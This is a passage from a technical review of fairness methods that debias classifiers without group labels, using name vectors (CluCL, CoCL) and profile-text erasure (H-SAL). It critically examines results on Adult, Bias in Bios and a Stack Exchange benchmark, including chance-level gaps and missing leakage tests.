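| Income, race unknown | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.122 |
| Public health insurance, sex unknown | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.079 |
| Fluid around the lungs, sex and race unknown | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.092 |

Most of what remains after adjustment probably comes from the proxy, and further changes to the model can do little to reduce it. With true labels, the proxy's contribution would be zero. The insurance limit is lowest partly because the data includes whether a person gave birth in the past year, which helps to identify women.

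These limits guarantee little for small groups. The error counts people outside the group as zero, so it cannot exceed the group's share of the population. A limit of 0.13 therefore holds for any group that makes up less than 13% of people, even if all its scores are as wrong as possible.

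## Name and profile-text vectors in place of labels

A classifier that predicts groups has to label someone named Alex as a man or a woman, or give a probability for each. The debiasing method avoids this step by using the numbers in a vector proxy H directly.

This can work because names that appear in similar contexts get similar word vectors. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) looked up first names from US birth records in three public sets of word vectors. They sorted the names into 12 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, without giving it any information about the people. In all three sets, the clusters differed by race, age and gender. One cluster consisted of evidently Israeli names, a group a US researcher might not have thought to define in advance.

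### What the covariance with a vector measures

The two main methods here both use the covariance between H and some other quantity s, such as a coordinate of X or a predicted probability. With two groups, this covariance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(s,H)=p(1-p)\,d_s\,\delta_H+E[\operatorname{Cov}(s,H\mid Z)].$$

Here p is the share of people with Z = 1, d_s is the difference between the groups' averages of s, and δ_H is the difference between their average vectors H. The first part is the group term. The rest, the within-group term, covers every other link between s and H. For example, some names are more common among older women than younger women, and age may also affect s.

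If the within-group term is zero and the groups' average vectors differ, the covariance is zero only when d_s is zero. H may then stand in for gender labels even if it predicts any one person's gender poorly, because the covariance averages over many people. If the within-group term is not zero, it can offset the group term, so the covariance can be zero even when d_s is not.

### Two penalties based on names

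Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, used name vectors to train fairer occupation classifiers. They averaged the vectors of each person's first and last names into one vector n, and added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\text{total loss}=\text{task loss}+\lambda\cdot\text{penalty}.$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both versions of the penalty depend on t, the probability the classifier gives to a person's true class, such as the probability of "surgeon" for a surgeon.

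The cluster penalty, CluCL, first sorts the name vectors into K clusters with k-means. For each class c, it compares the average of t between every pair of clusters u and v:

$$\text{CluCL}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_c\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{u\neq v}\left(\bar t_{c,u}-\bar t_{c,v}\right)^2.$$

If surgeons in one of two clusters get an average probability of 0.8 and surgeons in the other get 0.6, the penalty for the surgeon class is 0.04. CluCL can only reduce differences that the clusters capture, so if the clusters follow gender alone, it does not reduce differences by race.

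The covariance penalty, CoCL, has no clusters. It computes the covariance of t with each coordinate of the name vector, separately for each class, and averages the lengths of the resulting vectors:

$$\text{CoCL}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_c\left\|\operatorname{Cov}(t,n\mid Y=c)\right\|.$$

Both penalties compare people with the same true occupation, so they measure something close to the TPR gap. If the within-group term is zero, a CoCL penalty of zero means that male and female surgeons get the same average probability of "surgeon", but their true positive rates can still differ. For example, a classifier choosing between two jobs with a cut-off of 0.5 might give every female surgeon 0.6, half of the male surgeons 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Both averages are 0.6, but the classifier recognises all of the women and only half of the men.

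Names appear only in the training penalty, not in the classifier's input, so the finished model runs without them. This also helps people with ambiguous names. A system that infers gender from names at deployment may mistake a woman named Alex for a man and fail to correct the bias against her. A model trained with CoCL treats her like any other woman with the same biography, so she benefits from what other women's names contributed to training, even if her own contributed little.

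### Results on Adult and Bias in Bios

Romanov and colleagues tested both penalties with a single-layer network on Adult and on Bias in Bios, with and without first names and pronouns in the text. The table shows averages over four runs. Balanced TPR is the average true positive rate over classes. The gaps are in percentage points, with the root mean square over classes first and the worst class second.

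| Data | Penalty | Balanced TPR | Gender gap | Race gap | Worst gender gap | Worst race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 79.5% | 29.9 | 12.0 | 30.3 | 14.8 |
| Adult | CluCL, λ = 1 | 78.8% | 27.8 | 12.1 | 29.7 | 14.5 |
| Adult | CluCL, λ = 2 | 79.3% | 25.9 | 8.5 | 28.2 | 11.4 |
| Adult | CoCL, λ = 1 | 79.4% | 21.5 | 9.1 | 25.1 | 11.9 |
| Adult | CoCL, λ = 2 | 79.0% | 16.3 | 8.0 | 20.1 | 10.9 |
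| Biographies, full text | None | 78.8% | 17.3 | 5.1 | 51.1 | 12.1 |
| Biographies, full text | CluCL, λ = 1 | 78.4% | 16.8 | 4.8 | 49.4 | 12.0 |
| Biographies, full text | CluCL, λ = 2 | 78.1% | 16.5 | 4.7 | 48.6 | 11.4 |
| Biographies, full text | CoCL, λ = 1 | 78.5% | 16.8 | 4.8 | 50.7 | 10.9 |
| Biographies, full text | CoCL, λ = 2 | 77.9% | 16.9 | 4.8 | 51.2 | 11.6 |
| Biographies, names and pronouns removed | None | 78.5% | 11.1 | 4.9 | 38.5 | 12.3 |
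| Biographies, names and pronouns removed | CluCL, λ = 1 | 78.2% | 10.7 | 4.8 | 38.3 | 11.2 |
| Biographies, names and pronouns removed | CluCL, λ = 2 | 77.8% | 11.2 | 4.6 | 39.5 | 10.7 |
| Biographies, names and pronouns removed | CoCL, λ = 1 | 78.0% | 10.9 | 4.7 | 38.8 | 11.7 |
| Biographies, names and pronouns removed | CoCL, λ = 2 | 77.5% | 10.8 | 4.6 | 38.7 | 10.9 |

On Adult, CoCL at λ = 2 nearly halved the gender gap and cut the race gap by a third, while lowering balanced TPR by half a point. At λ = 6, the gaps were only 4.6 points for gender and 3.8 for race, but balanced TPR was 7.3% lower than without a penalty. Eliminating the gender gap reduced balanced TPR to 50%, which is no better than guessing. CoCL did better than CluCL at the same λ, but their λ scales aren't comparable. CluCL squares the differences between clusters, so its penalty, unlike CoCL's, weakens as those differences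 shrink.

The Adult result is less impressive than it looks, because Adult contains no names. Romanov and colleagues assigned names using the recorded race and gender labels. They sorted real first names into four pools, such as "white" and "female", and randomly drew a name for each person from the pool that matched the person's labels. Every name therefore agrees with its owner's labels and is linked to the person's job, age or education only through race and gender. A real name would be linked to these things in other ways too.

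Real first names are a much weaker signal of race than the names assigned in the Adult experiment. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) provided the experiment's list of names by race, compiled from 2.7 million first-name records in US mortgage data. In a separate sample of 20,000 applicants, most Black applicants had a first name whose bearers were less than 20% Black. The experiment could never give a non-white person a name whose bearers were mostly white, because it counted every such name as white.

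The Adult classifier also received sex and race as inputs. Without a penalty, it put a large positive weight on being male and a large negative one on being female, and CoCL moved both much closer to zero. Deleting the sex and race columns might have produced some of the same improvement. Romanov and colleagues don't report a comparison with that approach or with an oracle that applies the same penalty using the true labels.

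On the biographies, which come with real names, the penalties made little difference. The best setting reduced the gender gap by 0.8 points, whereas deleting names and pronouns without any penalty reduced it by 6.2. After that deletion, one setting made the gap slightly worse and none changed it by more than 0.4 points, so these differences may be noise.

Overfitting is one likely reason. The network had a separate weight for each of more than 11,000 words in each occupation, so it could reduce the penalty on the training biographies in ways that did not carry over to new ones. With CluCL at λ = 2, the gender gap was 5 points on the training data, while the gaps on the test data were all above 10 points. Standard remedies for overfitting helped but did not solve the problem. The Adult data had fewer inputs and only two classes, which made overfitting less likely.

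The race results on biographies have a further weakness because nobody recorded the subjects' race. Romanov and colleagues inferred it from first and last names, using a random draw to settle uncertain cases. The penalty and the test therefore use the same names. A smaller race gap means that the classifier treats people with typically white and non-white names more alike, but it may not treat white and non-white people more alike.

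### What a name vector can miss

*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence on what names reveal. In one test on nearly 20,000 academic authors who had reported their own identity, name-based tools misclassified 55–75% of people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but fewer than 10% of those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean. Gender is also hard to infer from some names. For example, many Chinese names lose their association with gender when written in the Latin alphabet.

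When a name doesn't indicate a person's group, developers who predict groups usually either assign the more common group, which causes systematic errors, or drop the person, which changes the make-up of the data. Using a name vector avoids that choice but can't restore the missing information. If a classifier underrates women because of words that many of them use, a penalty based on names may correct the error for all women, even if only some have names that indicate their gender. But if it underrates a particular group of women for a reason specific to that group, and their names don't indicate that they are women, the penalty may not reduce the gap.

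Vectors from current language models may add another problem. These models split text into tokens, and a common word is usually a single token while a rarer one is several. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked 12 tokenisers, the programs that do the splitting. Among 7,469 fairly common first names, 47.2% of those associated with White people were a single token in at least one tokeniser, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. The figure was 64.8% for White men's names and 12.1% for Black women's names. Frequency and length explained only part of the difference.

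Nayeem and Rafiei then compared single-token names with names split into several tokens, using names from the same demographic group matched for frequency and length. The models' internal predictions of words about competence or trustworthiness still differed between the two kinds of name. The study did not use name vectors for debiasing, but it suggests that these vectors may represent some groups less consistently than others, and that differences between the vectors partly reflect how a tokeniser splits the names.

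### Erasure with profile text

Names are short, and a profile can say much more about a person. H-SAL, which Shao and colleagues proposed in June 2026, uses it for erasure. It follows the steps of SAL, with a profile-text vector H in place of the label Z. The cross-covariance matrix becomes

$$\Omega=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i h_i^{\top}.$$

Here x and h are centred on zero. The published formula omits this centring, but the accompanying theory assumes it. H-SAL then projects out of X the first k directions, now those that vary most strongly with the profile text.

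The method never refers to a particular attribute, so a single erasure has to serve for gender, country and anything else that profiles reveal.

A two-value label gives SAL one direction to remove. H can give up to as many directions as there are dimensions in the smaller of the two vectors, so the developer can gradually raise k, the number of directions removed. Shao and colleagues used k = 50 in their main experiments, where H-SAL often matched or beat erasure with labels.

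The formula from earlier in this section shows when the replacement is exact. For two groups,

$$\Omega=p(1-p)\,\delta_X\delta_H^{\top}+E[\operatorname{Cov}(X,H\mid Z)],$$

where δ_X is the difference between the groups' average X. If the profile and the task text have nothing in common except Z, the within-group term disappears and Ω has a single direction, δ_X. That is the direction SAL finds with true labels. A weak link between H and Z makes this direction harder to estimate from limited data, but it doesn't change the direction itself.

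In practice, profiles and answers have much else in common. For example, one user in the Stack Exchange data mentions the programming language C# in his profile and answers a question about it. Shared topics like this probably account for much of the covariance, and H-SAL ranks directions by their covariance with the profile, whatever its cause. Suppose X and H each have one coordinate for topic and one for gender. If the topic coordinates have a covariance of 0.9 and the gender coordinates have a covariance of 0.3, then k = 1 removes topic and leaves gender untouched. Setting k = 2 removes gender as well, but leaves nothing useful in X.

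*LEACE* proves that a projection prevents linear prediction of Z only if it removes every direction of X that covaries with Z. H-SAL therefore succeeds completely if its first k directions cover δ_X. A larger k makes this more likely but removes more task information, and a developer without labels cannot check whether k is large enough.

H-SAL also differs from CoCL in that it computes a covariance over everybody instead of within each true class, so even a perfect proxy would leave it open to leakage within classes. A variant of LEACE proposed by He and colleagues removes the differences in averages within each class, but it needs training data labelled with both Y and Z. A developer could in principle compute Ω separately for each class, using H in place of Z.

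### Whether covariance passes through the profile text

Shao and colleagues base their method on the premise that if X and H each covary with Z, then X and H should covary in an overlapping way. They acknowledge that this does not always hold and give two counterexamples.

In the additive case, H and Z are independent and X is a weighted sum of both. In the simplest version, X = Z + H, where Z and H have equal variance, so X has a correlation of 0.71 with each. If X is a vector and H and Z influence it along different directions, H-SAL removes the influence of H and leaves that of Z.

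The other case uses exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose Z and H are each 1 for half of the people and agree for 80% of them, and X is the exclusive-or of Z and H. X is then 1 for 20% of people whether Z is 0 or 1, and the same is true for H. X therefore covaries with neither Z nor H, even though Z and H are strongly related.

Neither example contradicts the premise as stated, because H does not covary with Z in the additive case and X does not in the exclusive-or case. The exclusive-or case is also harmless for erasure, since X alone gives no information about Z. A third example does contradict the premise. Suppose half of all users write in a certain dialect and half mention a certain region in their profile, independently of each other, and Z = 1 for everyone who does at least one of these. Everyone who writes in the dialect has Z = 1, compared with half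 of the others, and the same is true of mentioning the region. X and H therefore both covary with Z. But because X and H are independent, the group term in Ω (1/12) and the within-group term (−1/12) cancel, so Ω is zero and H-SAL has nothing to remove.

#### The lower bound

Strong enough correlations do carry over. Let x, h and z be single numbers computed from X, H and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Let a be the correlation of x with h, and b that of z with h. Each variable can then be split into a part explained by h and a remainder unrelated to it:

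$$x=a\,h+\sqrt{1-a^2}\;x',\qquad z=b\,h+\sqrt{1-b^2}\;z'.$$

Multiplying these and averaging gives

$$\rho(x,z)=ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\rho(x',z').$$

The lowest possible value occurs when the remainders are perfectly opposed, with a correlation of −1. Shao and colleagues assume that none of the correlations is negative, so their lower bound is

$$f(a,b)=\max\left\{0,\;ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\right\}.$$

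With two correlations of 0.8, the lower bound on the third is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. With two of 0.7, it is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so the third correlation may not be positive. In general, for two positive correlations a and b, the bound is above zero only when a² + b² exceeds 1. The additive case lies exactly on this boundary, with two correlations of about 0.71 and a third of zero.

The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* gives this proof and also shows that the third correlation is typically higher than in the worst case. For variables chosen at random subject to the two given correlations, the third averages their product, which is 0.64 for two correlations of 0.8, 0.49 for two of 0.7, and only 0.09 for two of 0.3.

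For vectors, the bound also depends on whether X and Z relate to the same part of H. Let ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ be the strongest correlations between any direction of X and Z, of X and H, and of H and Z. Let g be the cosine of the angle between the direction of H most related to X and the direction most related to Z. Under a condition on the signs, Shao and colleagues prove that

$$\rho_1\ge f\big(\rho_2,\,f(\rho_3,\,g)\big).$$

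The figures above assume perfect alignment, with g = 1. At g = 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees, which the paper gives as 45), the inner value is only 0.07 even with ρ₃ = 0.9, and the bound is above zero only if ρ₂ exceeds 0.997. The bound also assumes that X, H and Z have been rescaled so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. H-SAL doesn't rescale them, so the directions it removes may not be those in the bound.

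### How much of the attribute can remain

The bound sets a minimum strength for the relationship between X and Z before erasure. It can't guarantee how much of Z an erasure removes, although Shao and colleagues suggest it could, because it doesn't constrain what is left afterwards.

For example, suppose X has two uncorrelated coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, and let H = x₁ and Z = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. The alignment is perfect, ρ₂ is 1 and ρ₃ is 0.8, so the bound correctly implies that some direction of X has a correlation of at least 0.8 with Z. H-SAL removes x₁, but the remaining coordinate, x₂, still has a correlation of 0.6 with Z.

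A limit on the remainder has to run in the other direction, and *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes* (2021) provides one. Its method, FairRF, is a close relative of CoCL that penalises the correlation between predictions and ordinary features that an expert considers related to the attribute. For gender in Adult, these are age, marital status and family relationship. If such a feature has a correlation of r with Z, and training makes the predictions uncorrelated with the feature, then

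$$|\rho(\hat Y,Z)|\le\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

A proxy that has a correlation of 0.8 with the attribute can therefore leave a correlation of up to 0.6, as in the example. To guarantee that less than 0.1 remains, the proxy's correlation must exceed 0.995.

A vector with many coordinates has an advantage over a single feature, because removing several features can reduce the remaining correlation with Z further than removing any one of them. If two uncorrelated features each have a correlation of 0.6 with Z, removing one leaves a correlation with Z of up to 0.8, while removing both leaves up to 0.53. For H-SAL, r becomes the correlation between Z and the best linear prediction of Z from H, and the limit holds only if k is large enough to remove all covariance between X and H.

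Profile text has a correlation with sensitive attributes far below 0.8. Shao and colleagues predicted two-value attributes from profile vectors with 62–75% accuracy, with groups of about equal size. If errors are equally common in both directions, 75% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5, which would allow a correlation of up to 0.87 to remain after erasure. The theory therefore guarantees very little, and the support for H-SAL comes from its measured results.

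## Labels against profile text in the Stack Exchange experiment

Shao and colleagues compared H-SAL with its labelled counterpart, SAL, on data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites where users vote on each other's posts. This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of supervision, because both methods edit the same vectors and differ only in whether they use profile text or labels to find the directions to remove. In the main results, H-SAL had the smaller TPR gap in 13 of 20 comparisons and SAL in 5, with 2 ties. However, H-SAL removed up to 25 times as many directions, and some of the gaps are no larger than chance would produce.

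### The benchmark

The task is to predict whether an answer is helpful from the question's title and the answer's text. An answer counts as helpful if its score from users' votes reaches 3 in the English-language community, or 2 in Stack Overflow (programming), Mathematics and Super User (computing). Half of the answers are helpful, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The proxy H encodes the "About Me" text on the profile of the person who wrote the answer. The researchers dropped people who had left this text empty, so the results cover only those who filled it in.

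They studied five attributes:

- Display name, with five groups that a clustering algorithm formed from embeddings of users' names.
- Gender, with two groups, inferred from display names. Names without a clear match in the baby-name records were left out.
- Country, with the five most common countries in each community, taken from the location that users typed into their profiles.
- Reputation, with two groups on either side of a threshold in the site's own points system.
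- Engagement, with two groups split by how active the user had been.

The vectors came from the final layer of three language models: BERT, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). No user appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. After each kind of erasure, a new logistic regression predicted helpfulness from the edited vectors. A control removed 50 random directions.

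The table gives accuracy followed by the TPR gap in percentage points, averaged over the three models. SAL removed about as many directions as there were groups (two or five), and H-SAL removed 50.

| Attribute | Community | No erasure | Random | Labels | Profile text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | Stack Overflow | 69.2%, 4.9 | 68.8%, 4.2 | 68.4%, 2.0 | 67.5%, 1.3 |
| | Mathematics | 64.0%, 4.8 | 63.8%, 4.4 | 62.8%, 2.8 | 62.1%, 1.6 |
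| | Super User | 71.1%, 4.1 | 71.1%, 4.3 | 70.9%, 4.4 | 70.1%, 2.9 |
| | English | 63.5%, 9.9 | 62.5%, 8.4 | 62.7%, 9.1 | 61.5%, 6.2 |
| Gender | Stack Overflow | 56.7%, 0.3 | 55.9%, 0.8 | 56.1%, 0.8 | 54.3%, 1.5 |
| | Mathematics | 54.7%, 2.8 | 55.0%, 2.8 | 55.1%, 2.8 | 53.3%, 1.4 |
| | Super User | 58.8%, 11.6 | 57.2%, 10.7 | 59.1%, 11.6 | 58.1%, 10.4 |
| | English | 54.3%, 9.9 | 52.9%, 11.7 | 54.4%, 9.8 | 52.4%, 9.5 |
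| Country | Stack Overflow | 67.4%, 11.5 | 67.0%, 10.8 | 66.8%, 3.4 | 65.1%, 2.0 |
| | Mathematics | 61.0%, 9.7 | 60.9%, 9.3 | 60.9%, 7.1 | 57.1%, 4.2 |
| | Super User | 63.4%, 7.0 | 63.2%, 6.9 | 63.1%, 3.0 | 62.5%, 3.5 |
| | English | 59.3%, 10.1 | 59.3%, 9.2 | 59.5%, 9.8 | 57.8%, 9.4 |
| Reputation | Stack Overflow | 69.2%, 8.6 | 68.8%, 7.7 | 68.4%, 0.2 | 67.5%, 0.3 |
| | Mathematics | 64.0%, 11.8 | 63.8%, 11.1 | 62.7%, 1.8 | 62.1%, 1.7 |
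| | Super User | 71.1%, 8.8 | 71.1%, 8.9 | 70.3%, 3.9 | 70.1%, 3.2 |
| | English | 63.5%, 9.8 | 62.5%, 9.0 | 62.2%, 4.9 | 61.5%, 4.9 |
| Engagement | Stack Overflow | 68.6%, 7.7 | 68.2%, 6.7 | 67.5%, 0.5 | 66.6%, 0.5 |
| | Mathematics | 63.6%, 8.5 | 63.4%, 7.6 | 62.5%, 2.1 | 61.2%, 1.8 |
| | Super User | 67.2%, 8.4 | 67.1%, 7.8 | 66.8%, 3.1 | 66.5%, 3.6 |
| | English | 63.6%, 9.6 | 63.0%, 7.6 | 62.2%, 3.6 | 61.7%, 6.5 |

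Profile text works as a signal for erasure. On Stack Overflow, the country gap fell from 11.5 points to 2.0 with text and 3.4 with labels, and text narrowed the gap more than labels did in all three models. Reputation gaps fell about as much with text as with reputation labels.

The table also understates a practical advantage of text. The display-name and reputation rows appear to use the same test answers, since their group sizes add up to the same totals. One text-based projection therefore shrank both gaps, whereas SAL needed a separate projection for each. The paper doesn't test how much performance SAL would lose if it removed the directions for all five attributes together, which would be a fairer comparison for a developer who cares about several attributes.

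### Comparisons with fewer directions

Shao and colleagues chose 50 directions for the main results because this gave the strongest debiasing overall, which can't be judged without Z. They also report results for fewer directions. With five text directions, there are as many text directions as label directions for country and display name, but the other attributes have only two label directions. Each cell below gives the gap with labels, followed by the gap with five text directions.

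| Attribute | Stack Overflow | Mathematics | Super User | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | 2.0, 1.6 | 2.8, 1.8 | 4.4, 3.7 | 9.1, 8.4 |
| Gender | 0.8, 1.1 | 2.8, 3.5 | 11.6, 12.4 | 9.8, 8.6 |
| Country | 3.4, 3.2 | 7.1, 8.4 | 3.0, 3.7 | 9.8, 7.4 |
| Reputation | 0.2, 2.1 | 1.8, 3.8 | 3.9, 6.2 | 4.9, 6.7 |
| Engagement | 0.5, 1.5 | 2.1, 3.5 | 3.1, 4.4 | 3.6, 7.0 |

Labels now gave the smaller gap in all eight comparisons for reputation and engagement, even though they removed fewer directions. Text gave the smaller gap in all four for display name, and the comparisons for country were evenly split. The next table shows how the overall results change as text removes more directions. The averages weight all 20 comparisons equally.

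| Method | Average gap | Average accuracy lost | Text better | Labels better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 8.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Labels | 4.3 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| Text, 5 directions | 5.0 | 1.0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Text, 10 directions | 4.6 | 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Text, 24 directions | 4.0 | 1.4 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| Text, 45 directions | 3.9 | 1.7 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Text, 50 directions | 3.8 | 1.8 | 13 | 5 | 2 |

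Profile text often matches or beats labels for strong erasure, but a direction learned from labels is usually more useful than one learned from text. One likely reason is that profiles and answers share topics.

Letting text use more directions is fair because a two-value label can't supply 50, but SAL could have used more than it did if the researchers had crossed each label with helpfulness. The experiment shows that H-SAL can compete with SAL, but not that profile text contains more useful information than a label.

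The random control doesn't fully show whether profile text is a good basis for choosing which directions to remove. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions and those of the other two models have 4,096, so 50 random directions contain on average 6.5% of the variance in BERT's vectors and 1.2% in the others. H-SAL selects directions with a large covariance, and the vectors tend to vary a lot in those directions. Removing the 50 leading principal components would therefore be a harder test, as it was for face vectors.

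### The cost in accuracy

Profile text gave lower accuracy than labels in all 20 main comparisons, by an average of 1.8 points. Predicting helpfulness from these vectors is hard. The classifiers were only 4 to 21 points better than guessing to begin with, so a small loss can be a large share of that margin.

Country on Mathematics is the clearest example. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1% with text, but only to 60.9% with labels. Text removed about 35% of the classifier's advantage over guessing, and labels about 1%. But text left a gap of 4.2 points instead of 7.1.

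Some of that improvement could come from worse predictions. If a developer replaced a random share of a classifier's decisions with coin flips, its advantage over guessing and its true gap would both shrink by that share. For the labelled result on Mathematics, using coin flips for about 41% of the answers would reduce the gap to 4.2 points and accuracy to roughly 56.4%. Profile text reached the same gap with 57.1% accuracy, so it was barely better than labels plus coin flips. On Stack Overflow, matching text's gap of 2.0 points this way would cut accuracy to about 60%. Text kept 65.1%, so worse predictions alone don't explain its smaller gap there.

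Using fewer text directions sometimes helps. On Mathematics, 24 directions left a country gap of 4.1 points at 57.9% accuracy, slightly better on both measures than 50 directions. Five directions left a gap of 8.4 points at 58.7% accuracy, worse on both than labels. The first five directions caused more than half of the accuracy loss seen with 50, but most of the reduction in the gap came from later ones. The first directions may mostly reflect what authors write about, which also helps in judging their answers.

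### How large a gap chance can produce

The test set for gender on Super User contains only 188 cases per group. If half of these are helpful answers, each true positive rate rests on about 94 cases. With a true positive rate r and m cases per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r(1-r)}{m}}.$$

With r equal to the classifier's accuracy of 58.8% and m = 94, the standard error is 7.2 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval for the gap in one class would extend about 14 points in each direction. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a normal approximation for gaps in positive decisions only if every count in the comparison is at least 30. The approximation is acceptable here by that rule, since 94 helpful answers would divide into about 55 that the model classifies correctly and 39 that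 it misses.

The reported gap combines the helpful and unhelpful classes and can't be negative, so chance errors don't average out to zero. A single classifier with no true gap would show a root-mean-square gap of 7.2 points by chance, and would reach the observed 11.6 points about 7% of the time. The reported figure averages three models, but they all predict the same test answers, so averaging removes only some of the noise.

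The difference between labels (11.6) and text (10.4) is much too small to interpret, since one answer changes a rate based on 94 cases by 1.1 points. Comparing two methods on the same answers cancels some noise, but if their classifiers disagreed on one answer in ten, chance would shift the gap in each class by about 4.6 points. The 1.2-point improvement over no erasure also came almost entirely from Mistral, where the gap fell from 15.2 to 11.2. The gap hardly changed for Llama and rose slightly for BERT.

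The same problem affects attributes with more groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that the measured variance between groups is, on average, the true variance plus the sampling variance of the groups' rates. On Adult, the uncorrected measure indicated clear differences in true positive rates by race and by age, but after their correction the data could not rule out zero difference. For the gap measure used here, with G groups and a standard error of σ_g for each group's rate, their result becomes

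$$E[\text{Gap}_c^2]=4\left(V+\frac{G-1}{G^2}\sum_g\sigma_g^2\right),$$

where V is the true variance between the groups. Setting V to zero gives the gap to expect from chance alone. The table shows the gap without erasure and, in brackets, this chance level. The estimates assume that half of each group's answers are helpful and that every group's true positive rate equals the overall accuracy.

| Attribute | Stack Overflow | Mathematics | Super User | English |
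|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | 4.9 (1.6) | 4.8 (2.5) | 4.1 (3.9) | 9.9 (7.0) |
| Gender | 0.3 (3.4) | 2.8 (2.9) | 11.6 (7.2) | 9.9 (6.1) |
| Country | 11.5 (1.6) | 9.7 (2.1) | 7.0 (3.8) | 10.1 (7.7) |
| Reputation | 8.6 (0.7) | 11.8 (1.0) | 8.8 (1.7) | 9.8 (3.4) |
| Engagement | 7.7 (0.5) | 8.5 (1.0) | 8.4 (1.8) | 9.6 (3.4) |

We can learn almost nothing about either method from the gender results, because none of the four starting gaps is clearly above chance. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the gender gaps are modest. They also take the low accuracy in these experiments as a sign that the task is harder when the groups are balanced. A likelier cause is the smaller training set, which had 912 cases for gender on Super User, compared with 19,202 for reputation. The reputation groups are balanced too, and accuracy on Super User was 71.1% there.

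Chance may also explain why no method seemed to work for country on English. The paper suggests that location cues are weaker there or harder to separate from the content of answers. However, the starting gap of 10.1 points is not far above the 7.7 expected from chance, and text reduced the gap from 13.0 to 6.3 points for BERT but increased it from 6.5 to 10.9 for Llama.

For display names, using text brought the gap slightly below the chance level in all four communities, while using labels left it slightly above. This fits a small advantage for text but is not strong evidence of one, especially on Super User, where there was no clear gap to remove.

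The more reliable differences are on Stack Overflow and Mathematics, which have much larger test sets. There, text with 50 directions left smaller country gaps than labels did, and labels left smaller reputation and engagement gaps than text with five directions did. Even these differences are less certain than the sample sizes imply, because the counts may not be of separate users. The paper calls them users in one place, but describes each row as an answer and says it divided the data by number of posts. If the counts are answers, prolific users contribute many related cases, and the sampling errors are larger than they would be for the same number of users.

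### What the labels record

The gender and display name comparisons compare one proxy with another, because both "labels" were derived from users' names. Country is closer to a recorded label because users stated their own location, although software had to convert it to a country.

Labels did best with few directions on reputation and engagement, which come straight from the platform's records. But these measure status and activity rather than demographic attributes. Reputation also partly measures the outcome. According to Stack Overflow, an upvote on an answer earns its author 10 points. The benchmark's threshold for high reputation is 121 points on Super User and 185 on English, so one popular answer can both count as helpful and put its author in the high-reputation group.

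In *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) found that this overlap between reputation and helpfulness was a serious obstacle in an earlier Stack Exchange dataset. They compared the top 1% of users by reputation with the bottom 98%, and posts that had at least four upvotes with posts that had none. On Portuguese posts encoded with BERT, erasure with reputation labels reduced the gap from 16.2 to 1.4 points, but accuracy fell from 78.3% to 58.7%. In the 2026 benchmark, erasure with reputation labels lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The earlier dataset was smaller and its groups were more extreme, which probably made reputation and helpfulness harder to separate.

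Shao and colleagues argue that profile text succeeds because it contains many related cues, such as place names, employers, signs of seniority and writing style, whereas a label is a coarse summary. In support, they show that the singular values for profile text decline gradually, so the covariance is spread over many directions. They also note that gaps often keep shrinking as H-SAL removes more directions, but hardly change when the removed directions are random.

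This explanation is plausible for country. Probes predicted a user's country from profile text with 48–67% accuracy, well above the 31–49% from always guessing the most common country. A person's town or university may reveal differences in writing among people from the same country, which a country label can't capture. But the researchers measured the difference in error rates between the groups that SAL's labels define, so these details help only if they affect that difference.

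The explanation fits display names less well, although the paper calls them the strongest case for text. Probes identified the name cluster from profile text with only 22–40% accuracy. Always guessing the largest cluster would have done better in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and community, and in the twelfth the probe was ahead by less than half a percentage point. The profiles may still contain some information about names, since a probe can do worse than the majority guess and still beat random guessing among five clusters. But the low accuracy makes it less likely that H-SAL succeeded by finding name-related directions. It may instead have reduced the gap by removing a broad set of directions, and some predictive accuracy with them.

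The paper lists several limits. It tests only SAL and its text-based variant, so methods such as INLP or LEACE might give different results on the same profiles. It covers one task on one network of websites, where people may describe themselves differently than they would elsewhere. The experiment also leaves out other signals, such as writing style and interaction history. The four communities offer some variety, but they all have the same voting system.

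### The missing leakage measurement

The paper's probes predict Z from the profile vector H, which confirms that the proxy contains some information about most attributes. The paper does not report how well a probe can predict Z from X after erasure. Its results therefore cover disparity but not leakage, and leakage can't be inferred from the smaller gaps because the two can change independently.

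If SAL removes every direction that covaries with the label, linear leakage should be low. H-SAL doesn't guarantee this, even when it removes 50 directions. Neither method should be expected to remove nonlinear traces of the attribute. Shao and colleagues found that nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender from word vectors after SAL had removed as many as 30 directions.

Every test answer in the benchmark has a value of Z, so linear and nonlinear probes on the edited vectors, at several values of k, would show whether profile text removes the attribute or mainly changes how the helpfulness classifier makes its errors. Until someone runs these probes, the results support using H-SAL to reduce some gaps in a developer's own classifier, but not to make vectors safe to share.

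## Finding groups when there is no attribute data

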